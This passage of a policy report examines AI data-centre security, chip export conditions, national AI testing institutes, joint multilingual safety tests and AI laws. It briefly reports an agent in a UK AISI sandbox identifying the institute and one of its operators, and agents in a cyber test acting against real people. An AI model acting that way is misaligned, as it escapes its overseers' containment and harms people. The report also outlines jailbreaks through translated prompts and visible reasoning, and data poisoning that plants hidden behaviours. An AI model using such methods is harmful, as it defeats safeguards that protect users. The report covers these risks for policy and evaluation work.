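However, the older standards don't fully suit AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring tools designed for office networks may not handle the volume of data exchanged between AI computers. Shutting down a suspicious machine also wastes expensive computing time. According to SecurityWeek, an analysis by Lava Labs found that chip shortages often lead operators of new AI data centres to choose processors that are worse at keeping users' work separate. Late entrants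 with less money or poorer access to chips probably face this choice more often.

Security standards for AI are being developed. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published in July 2026, is NIST's first draft on AI data centre security. It responds to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). A NIST (2026) workshop agenda from that month listed talks on a RAND standard for level 3, a proposed standard for level 5 and a US government framework. Late entrants that wait for the final versions may find security practices easier to adopt than the leaders did.

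### Why the highest levels may not

The proposed standard for level 5 shows how much harder the last steps are. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force with help from security staff at leading AI companies. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want to reach a point by 2028 or 2029 where a company could switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

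The switch can be that quick only if the company starts preparing years earlier. It needs shielded buildings, and it has to persuade chip makers to add protections while they are still designing the chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a neighbouring processor for some of their protection, so an attacker who controls that processor may be able to bypass that protection. A late entrant that buys few chips will have little influence over Nvidia's designs, though it could benefit from protections that larger customers obtain.

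Level 5 would also slow research. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in a sealed-off part of the network, inside a single building, where computers run only code that the company has tested and signed. Staff would carry large transfers between buildings on encrypted drives. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, which would hurt a company that rents its chips from several data centres. A company racing to catch up has more reason than a leader to avoid such delays.

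Private companies may also be unable to vet their staff well enough to keep out foreign spies, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether governments need to do the vetting. A national programme could have an advantage because its government can run the background checks. But RAND warns that a company would find it much harder to protect its weights if its own country's intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

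The security level a company needs can rise even if its model stays the same. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the highest level, partly because AI will help attackers who have few resources. Defences that keep out a criminal gang today may fail once that gang can use a model that finds and exploits software flaws.

Self-interest gives a company a reason to protect its models, but not to buy every security measure that would benefit society. Suppose that theft of a model would cost its owner $500 million and everyone else $5 billion, and that a security measure cuts the annual chance of theft by two percentage points. The measure is worth 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million a year to the owner, but 0.02 × $5.5 billion = $110 million a year to society. If it costs $40 million a year, an owner that counts only its own losses won't pay for it. In *Governance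 Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They expect security to remain uneven across AI companies if market forces are the only incentive. They also warn that very strict rules could keep small companies out.

### What open weights change

RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer publishes them. But an open developer still has secrets to protect before the release. If someone had stolen GLM-5.3's weights during the two weeks Z.ai held them back, the delay would have protected nobody.

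A developer that publishes its best models may also never learn to guard one. If it later trains a model it considers too dangerous to publish, it will need security level 3 or 4, which it can't build in a few weeks. It might then publish the model anyway, or keep it on servers that a capable thief could break into.

Open release doesn't reveal everything about how the developer trained the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways outsiders could obtain training methods and design know-how, and proposes five security levels for protecting them. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some of it can leak in a short conversation. In early 2023 a hacker read OpenAI employees' discussions of their technology on an internal forum without reaching the systems that held the models. Companies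 could avoid such leaks by restricting what engineers may discuss, but this might also make it harder for those engineers to teach outsiders about safety.

An open developer that runs a chatbot also has to protect its users' data, as DeepSeek's exposed database showed, and guard against tampering. An attacker who plants harmful examples in the training data may be able to give the model a hidden behaviour, which will remain in downloaded copies even if the developer finds it. Thiergart and colleagues propose isolating and screening all outside data, but they acknowledge that current methods can't reliably catch a skilled attacker.

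### Security conditions on chips

Many developers depend on American chips, so the US government can demand security in exchange for them. In 2024, G42 agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei as part of a partnership with Microsoft. That October, the US Commerce Department began approving foreign data centres in advance, so that they could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it wanted high standards of physical and computer security, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The host country also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

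In January 2025, the Biden administration went further with a rule that offered the most advanced American models, and the large groups of chips needed to train them, to buyers that accepted certain safety and security measures (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it.

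Separate deals took its place. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Both had to meet what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements. The department didn't list these in its announcement, so outsiders can't tell which of RAND's levels they resemble.

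The United Arab Emirates got much easier terms in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export* (Federal Register, 2026) lets the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, and American companies such as Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Saudi companies still needed licences.

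The Commerce Department decides case by case which other companies to approve. It considers American security and foreign policy interests, and how well the applicant has complied with export rules. It also has an officer in the Emirates who works with local authorities to stop smuggling. These checks mainly concern where the chips go, so a company could pass them while leaving its models poorly guarded.

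Approval can also depend on politics. The department said it would look favourably on chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had invested $2 billion using a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the decision and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the security risks.

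The United States tightened its rules elsewhere on 16 November 2026, mainly to stop Chinese companies from training models in other countries' data centres. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres and chip exporters must now investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. Exporters also need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The companies that profit from a sale are now responsible for much of the checking. The rules again focus more on who uses the chips than on how well those users protect their models.

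The Emirati terms come up for review sooner than most. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. If the two firms haven't become American companies by then, they will have to apply again, and the department could ask them to show how they protect their weights.

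## What does a country need before it can test models itself?

A government that asks an AI company how well it tests or guards its models needs people who can check the answer. Britain has gone furthest in hiring them, so its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the best guide to what the work requires. A country needs skilled staff, the money to keep them, computing power, access to models, legal authority, a safe place to run dangerous tests, and someone in charge who will act on the results. A rich country can hire staff and buy computers fairly quickly, but the rest depends more on foreign companies and on politics.

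### Staff and pay

UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The British government set it up in November 2023, and by May 2024 it had over 30 researchers and had published its first technical results. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

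Few countries could build a team that fast. The institute's research leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) mentions other staff from intelligence agencies and technology companies. Britain already had many such people, partly because Google DeepMind is based in London.

UK AISI pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people into government. Early access to unreleased models is probably part of the attraction, and an institute without it would have to offer something else. Federal pay in the United States tops out at around $250,000, which America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls a fraction of what industry offers even middling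 AI staff.

IFP, a Washington think tank, has estimated what the American government's testing centre would need. It put the full yearly cost of an employee at about $350,000, including the expense of running the office, and added 10% for other overheads. On top of that subtotal, it allowed 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing. So

yearly cost = staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

which is about $454,000 per person. An institute with 20 testers and three support staff would cost about $10.4 million a year at American wages. It would cost less in Nairobi or Jakarta, although the best testers there could leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

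### Computing power

Computing accounts for only about $700,000 of that $10.4 million. For closed models, the institute mostly pays for tokens. For open-weight models, it has to supply the hardware. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Loading them takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or two ordinary eight-chip servers, which most governments could afford to rent.

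Long tests of many models cost more, but UK AISI warned against economising on them in July 2026, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). UK AISI has priority access to British public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, which almost no newcomer could match. A small institute can at least avoid waste by using optstop, a free tool from UK AISI that keeps a test running where the result is still uncertain and stops it where the estimate is already precise.

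### Access and legal authority

An institute can easily get access to open-weight models and to closed models already on sale. It needs the developer's help to test a closed model before release or with its safeguards switched off. UK AISI has no legal power to demand that help.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until American agencies had tested them. The official explanation was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The administration then reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which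 is long enough for a company to launch a model. Smaller countries can hardly count on early access if one request from Washington can shut out the institute that other governments copy.

A law could require companies to provide access to their models for testing, but a developer with few customers in a country might stop selling there. The European Union is a large enough market to try such a law. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. A smaller country has most power over its own developers. South Korea, for example, has paid for computing power for companies in its national model programme. A government that does this can make outside testing a condition of the money without passing a new law.

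### Dangerous tests and dangerous results

An institute also has to keep its tests from harming anyone. UK AISI failed to do this in August 2026, when agents in a cyber test took action against real people. It had seen a milder warning in April, when its engineers put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox to see how much it could learn about its surroundings. Despite their precautions, the agent identified the institute, worked out who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

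Test results can be as dangerous as the tests themselves. A successful cyber test may produce a working attack, and a biology test may show which steps of making a pathogen a model can explain. The institute therefore needs vetted staff, isolated computers and rules about who may read what. Britain and the United States can borrow much of this from their security agencies. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre leads only unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. IFP expects other agencies to help develop tests that need expertise in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A country with no such agencies may be safer leaving those tests to others.

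### Making the findings count

UK AISI can't stop a developer from releasing a model. It works mainly by telling developers about problems early enough to fix them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. This is good evidence that developers learn from the institute, but weaker evidence that a developer would delay a release because of a bad result.

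The American centre has had more trouble. It began as the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now CAISSI. IFP put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, and estimated that a minimal version would cost $26 million and one that could do everything the administration had asked of it would cost $84 million. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A House committee approved his bill in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

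In the same week, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about reports that it had ordered the centre to stop publishing its findings. The centre completed its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July and published it. But by November it had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). Its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

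Testers who report to the White House may have more influence over what the government does. But outsiders can no longer judge whether the testers worked well or whether politics affected their conclusions. Other countries also lose test results they could have used for free.

### What other countries have built

Most other institutes are much smaller than Britain's, and several are little more than a new name for researchers who already had jobs elsewhere.

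| Country | Body | Size, budget or home | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff | Tests leading models before and after release |
| United States | CAISSI | About $15 million in 2026 | Tests American and foreign models under voluntary agreements |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Part of a government technology agency | Guidance and joint tests |
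| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | A university centre founded in 2022 with S$50 million for digital trust in general | Testing methods, especially for Asian languages |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | About 30 staff planned at its launch in 2024 | Research and testing within a state electronics institute |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Draws on universities and other partners | Research on safety tools and local risks |
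| Kenya | No institute of its own when it joined the international network in 2024 | None | Takes part in joint tests |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | A coalition of existing institutions | Represents China abroad and advises the government |

India's government approved the five-year IndiaAI Mission in 2024, with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.2 billion). More than 40% of that goes to computing power, while 20.46 crore, or 0.2%, goes to safe and trusted AI. Some imbalance is natural, because chips cost far more than researchers. But the safety money is only about $2.4 million over five years, a quarter of what the hypothetical 23-person institute would cost in one year.

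China chose a coalition for different reasons. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the coalition, CnAISDA, as a way to speak to foreign institutes with one voice without officially choosing one Chinese organisation over the others. CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, but some of its members do, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, the think tank that rated open-source coding models. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of this testing is sometimes unclear.

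Canada, France and India have also built such coalitions. The arrangement is cheap and quick, and it suits a country whose few experts already work at universities. But no member has to test a particular model by a particular date, so each can assume that another is doing it.

### What the international network does

An international network of AI safety institutes has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It grew out of the 2024 Seoul summit and first met in San Francisco that November. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the network's founders wanted members to share research, develop tests together and agree on what basic terms mean. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,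 Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

China, India and the United Arab Emirates aren't members of the network, although all three have developers with ambitious models. The network compares methods, and in July 2026 it met in Seoul to continue work on a document of best practice. It doesn't certify models, or inspect its members as ICAO inspects aviation regulators. The members don't all want the same things from the network. CAISI wrote in February 2026 that it would use the discussions to advance American interests as well as better measurement.

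The network's most practical work is joint testing. In a trial before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to make up facts and its ability in different languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

### One test in ten languages

A larger exercise in 2025 tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as the leaders, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also taking part. The participants tested the open-weight models Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin,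 Swahili and Telugu.

They translated more than 6,000 prompts, roughly 600 for each language. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. A second AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human speakers of the language also assessed answers.

Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and the differences varied by type of harm. Each language had only about 120 prompts for each of the five types of harm. With so few prompts, a gap of five percentage points between two languages could easily be due to chance, so the exercise is a poor basis for ranking languages.

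The testing was more useful for showing where the method went wrong. The AI judge and the human reviewers sometimes disagreed, more often in some languages than in others. An institute that relied on the judge alone might therefore think a model was less safe in Telugu than in French when only the marking was worse. Human reviewers also needed clearer instructions, because an answer can begin with a refusal and then give useful help anyway.

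Literal translation was another problem. Translating a prompt that asks for help stealing an American's Social Security number into Swahili tests the model's Swahili, but a Kenyan criminal is more likely to want a national identity number or access to a mobile-money account. The participants concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to local life, which requires knowing the country as well as the language.

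The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). The participants were again more interested in problems with the methods than in the models' scores.

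These exercises let a small new institute find out whether it is testing competently, which few other arrangements do. If Kenya and Britain run the same test on the same model and get different results, Kenyan testers can ask their British colleagues what they did differently. But the exercises have mostly used public tests and models that anyone can obtain, so they give little practice in testing unreleased models or assessing biological weapons risks.

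### What national model programmes publish

Several governments now support domestic models, often to serve languages that American companies neglect. The technical reports for these models include safety tests, but rarely the tests for catastrophic risks that leading developers run.

| Model | Who made it | Published safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (2025) | Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre | Social bias, toxic language and responses to harmful requests |
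| K2 Think (2025) | An Emirati state university and G42 | Refusals, long conversations, jailbreaks, and cybersecurity and data protection |
| EXAONE 3.5 (2024) | LG AI Research, South Korea | Bias, hate, illegal acts and sensitive subjects, in Korean |
| SEA-LION (since 2023) | AI Singapore, a national programme | Recognition of toxic language in South-East Asian languages |

K2 Think's report is the most open about the model's weaknesses. The model averaged 0.75 out of 1 across four groups of tests. It did best at staying safe through long conversations (0.89) and worst on cybersecurity and data protection (0.56). Within hours of its release, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI got around its restrictions. The model showed users its reasoning, including the rules it was applying, so each failed attempt helped the researcher improve the next. The published tests included jailbreaks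 but evidently not this method.

SEA-LION's developers instead warned on the download pages of several versions that they had not trained the model for safety, and told users to do this themselves. That is honest, and a bank or ministry can act on it, but a small business that only wants a chatbot in Thai probably can't do that training.

The tests in the table measure how a model responds to a harmful request. They aren't dangerous-capability evaluations, so they don't show how much the model could help a skilled attacker who had removed its safeguards.

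The omission is defensible for now. These models were well behind the frontier when they came out, and anyone planning an attack could download a stronger one. A national programme could cheaply check whether its own model is still behind by running a public cyber test on it and on a stronger open-weight model that UK AISI has already assessed. If its own model did far worse with the same elicitation effort, a full evaluation would add little. If the results were close, the programme would need better tests before publishing the weights. South Korea and the Emirates are likely to be the first to need them, because they are spending heavily to catch up.

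Many national models are also built on another developer's model. K2 Think builds on Alibaba's Qwen, versions of SEA-LION on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and India's Sarvam-M on a Mistral model. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that further training made models more likely to answer harmful requests, even when the training data was harmless. A developer that trains a model further to add a language therefore needs to test its safety again, even if the original developer tested it thoroughly.

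### Three routes for a country with little capacity

A country could build its own institute, share one with its neighbours, or rely on tests done elsewhere. A full institute is hard to justify for a country with no advanced developer. It would spend perhaps $10 million a year and compete with local companies for the few people who can do the work, and it still might not get access to foreign models before release. The case is much stronger for a country with a developer near the frontier, because its institute may be the only one that can insist on testing that developer's models.

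Countries can cut the cost by sharing an institute. If eight countries split the $10.4 million equally, each would pay $1.3 million. Each could also hire two testers of its own for local work, for about $900,000 in total, and still spend about a fifth of what a separate institute would cost. Poorer countries already do something similar in aviation, where a joint agency helps East African states share inspectors. The European Union's AI Office, which serves 27 countries, shows that a shared body can run demanding AI tests.

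The EU had shared laws and a shared budget long before it had an AI Office, and most regions have neither. Eight governments sharing an institute would have to agree on which models to test first and who may read a report about biological weapons. One of them may own the company whose model looks dangerous. The institute could start with work that causes fewer arguments, such as translating prompts and testing models that anyone can download.

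A country can rely on other people's tests at almost no cost. UK AISI publishes much of its research and gives away Inspect, its testing software, and both British and American testers have assessed leading Chinese open-weight models. But a country that depends on these results has no say in what gets tested, and the American centre's silence since the summer shows how quickly results can stop coming. Foreign institutes are also unlikely to test a Kenyan or Indonesian model unless it becomes popular abroad.

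Another objection is that imported tests miss local languages and local harms. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) gives the best-known evidence. The researchers machine-translated 520 harmful requests that GPT-4 nearly always refused in English. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, and the 2025 joint exercise found much smaller differences between languages, though it used different models and mostly more common languages.

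The objection applies more to some tests than to others. A model that can break into a company's network is dangerous in every country, and an attacker can use it in English, so a good British cyber test is nearly as informative in Nairobi as in London. But a British institute may never think to check whether a model refuses a request in Swahili, or whether it repeats a rumour that could start ethnic violence before an election.

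Most countries could therefore rely on foreign tests of dangerous abilities and do the local testing themselves. Local testing is also cheaper, because it depends more on knowing the country than on rare technical skill. In late 2024 Singapore ran a red-teaming exercise in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four models, working in their own languages as well as English. Two or three testers with Inspect, a rented server and good contacts at local universities could organise something similar, and could also explain foreign test reports to their government.

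## Do laws, customers or competitors push late entrants to adopt?

A developer can ignore advice from a public testing institute more easily than a fine, a lost contract or a scandal. Late entrants have faced all of these since 2025. They have usually responded fastest when a demand was narrow and refusing it meant an immediate loss. Few of those demands concerned dangerous capabilities.

### What the new laws require

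The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Regulators presume such a risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, these companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 details how companies can comply with the Act. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show compliance in some other way. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. They also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find qualified people. A late entrant might often qualify for the first exception, because its model may resemble a leader's older one.

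The Code also covers governance, where late entrants had the most to borrow from the best frameworks. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a signatory must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Most frameworks left out internal audit, so the assurance requirement could require real changes.

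California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply from a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, and impose their most extensive duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. National Law Review describes California's penalties and reporting deadlines, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists New York's fines.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
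|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties of the largest developers | Test models, reduce risks, secure models | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use every three months | Register with the state and publish a safety framework |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in danger |
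| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Registration open, in force from 1 January 2027 |

For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, while a single Californian fine is at most $1 million. The EU can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

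New York has a stronger tool than its fines. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. This is a little like the licence that the Emirati reactor at Barakah needed, except that the developer only has to file a document and pay its share of the costs, and nobody has to agree that the model is safe.

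Both American laws omit a requirement for outside evaluation, which would have tested competence. CSIS reports that drafts of both laws included it but legislators removed it, in New York after fierce opposition. Illinois kept the requirement in a similar law, which takes effect in 2027.

### Did frameworks improve as the deadlines neared?

xAI's December 2025 revision, which weakened little, came two days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic published a separate document that month to explain how it would comply with the Californian law. On 31 July 2026, two days before the EU could start enforcing its rules, Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had set out how its work matched the Code. The Future of Life Institute likewise found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the American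 and European deadlines approached.

The laws probably affected when companies published their frameworks, but it is less clear that they made the promises stricter. xAI published a weaker version of its framework in June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect and a month before the EU deadline. Five other companies had not updated their frameworks by July, though some may have filed other documents or dealt with regulators privately. The biggest rush to publish came before the Paris summit in February 2025, when none of these duties applied yet.

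SB 53 may even encourage vague promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less, for example by writing "may" instead of "will". This can't be the main reason companies weakened their frameworks, because OpenAI was already doing so in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed the law.

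SB 53 makes it riskier for a large developer to change its framework quietly, because it must publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change. Zhu found no published explanation for any of xAI's revisions, but the study's data ended in July 2026, about when the 30-day deadline for the June revision passed.

Companies also influence legislators. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. CSIS finds that the more modest state proposals, which mirror industry practice, became law, while the strictest ones failed. Such laws require little of Anthropic or OpenAI. They could matter more for a late entrant, which might otherwise never write a safety framework, but only if the laws apply to it.

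### Mistral and DeepSeek

Mistral is a good test of European law because it is based in France and can't easily leave the EU market. In July 2025, it was one of the first companies to say it would sign the Code. Yet it came last in the Future of Life Institute's index and had still not published a framework.

Meta refused to sign the Code and then published a much fuller framework, so whether a company signed was a poor guide to its publicly visible practices.

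Mistral's result mostly shows what European law achieved before anyone could enforce it. The duties had applied since August 2025, but the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could issue fines. Mistral may also have given the AI Office an unpublished framework, which the Code allows. Outsiders don't know for certain that the flagship, Mistral Large 3, is above the EU's compute threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that an earlier model, Mistral Large 2, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, but such estimates can be very inaccurate.

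The AI Office began enforcement on 24 August 2026 by sending developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It expected developers to have checked whether their models pose a systemic risk, and either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. It asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions. Their answers could show the AI Office whether Mistral has a private framework, though the public might not find out.

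The AI Office has few people to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). But the Office can get help from people who see problems first, through channels it has opened for whistleblowers, the public and companies that build on other developers' models.

Late entrants can respond quickly to a narrow demand, as DeepSeek did in South Korea. In February 2025, the country's privacy regulator found problems with how DeepSeek handled personal data, and the company suspended new downloads of its app there. By late April, about ten weeks later, it had revised its privacy policy, stopped sending users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. The regulator then allowed downloads to resume.

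Privacy is easier to regulate than dangerous-capability testing, because a regulator can read a privacy policy and observe where data goes. Blocking an app also doesn't stop people from using weights they have already downloaded. But the case fits how Chinese companies handle content rules at home.

### How compute thresholds miss latecomers

Developers can train an equally capable model with fewer operations each year as their methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability first took 10²⁶ operations, then after t years it takes

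operations needed = 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

| Time since the leader's model | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 10 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 12 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 16 months | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |

The compute needed to match the capability falls below the EU threshold after a little over 15 months, and below the American one almost at once. Even if the leader used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a follower could match its model about five months later with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A five-month lag is realistic, since by CAISI's figures GLM-5.2 was four to six months behind American models.

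The sixfold figure is an average for general ability, and the computing needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall more slowly or more quickly. A follower may also lack the leader's best methods and use more computing instead. American lawmakers have closed one loophole by counting the computing used in later training of the model as well as in the original run.

The American threshold may already miss some models from leading developers as well as those from late entrants. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic could still count as a large frontier developer if it trained one model above the threshold, but the duties that apply to each frontier model wouldn't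 cover the models below it.

CSIS, citing Epoch AI, counted only three models above the American threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more exceeded only the European threshold. Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders may not know which models the laws cover.

The revenue test exempts more late entrants. It spares a university or a small start-up the cost of a full compliance programme, which is reasonable if their models are weak. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a new company can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it has many customers, and a company that gives away its model's weights may never earn much from them.

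The next table applies both tests to four invented developers that operate in the EU, California and New York. None of them has trained a larger model before.

| Developer | Operations used | Revenue last year | EU's strictest duties | Fullest American duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established leader | 2 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded newcomer | 2 × 10²⁶ | $200 million | Yes | No |
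| Efficient team in a large company | 3 × 10²⁵ | $20 billion | Yes | No |
| Efficient newcomer | 8 × 10²⁴ | $200 million | Only if the EU designates its model | No |

The newcomer in the second row would still have to report serious incidents to California, because that duty applies regardless of revenue. Nobody in the last two rows would have any duties to the American states under these laws.

The last row shows why the EU's power to designate a model below its threshold is useful. The Commission can consider a model's abilities and number of users as well as its training, so it could designate a small, efficient model that turned out to be good at hacking. But someone has to discover that ability first, and developers with little interest in testing are less likely to report it.

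California legislators considered a slower version of this power but dropped it. Under one draft of SB 53, the attorney general would have reported to the legislature if smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, could create a catastrophic risk. The legislature would then have needed to pass another law to cover those developers.

### What customers ask for

A law that covers few developers can affect others through their customers. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman expects the act to affect many New York businesses through the checks that companies run on their suppliers. For example, a bank that has read OpenAI's safety framework might ask Mistral or Cohere for theirs. This is a forecast from a firm that advises such businesses, but it is plausible because buyers often copy their questions from existing standards.

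G42 is the clearest case of a late entrant changing its practice to win business. It agreed to remove Huawei equipment as part of its partnership with Microsoft. G42 wanted the partnership and American chips, and Microsoft could state exactly what it wanted in return. Neither condition holds for most safety tests. A bank may care a lot about whether a chatbot leaks its clients' data, but it gains no particular benefit if the developer also tests whether the model can help make a pathogen.

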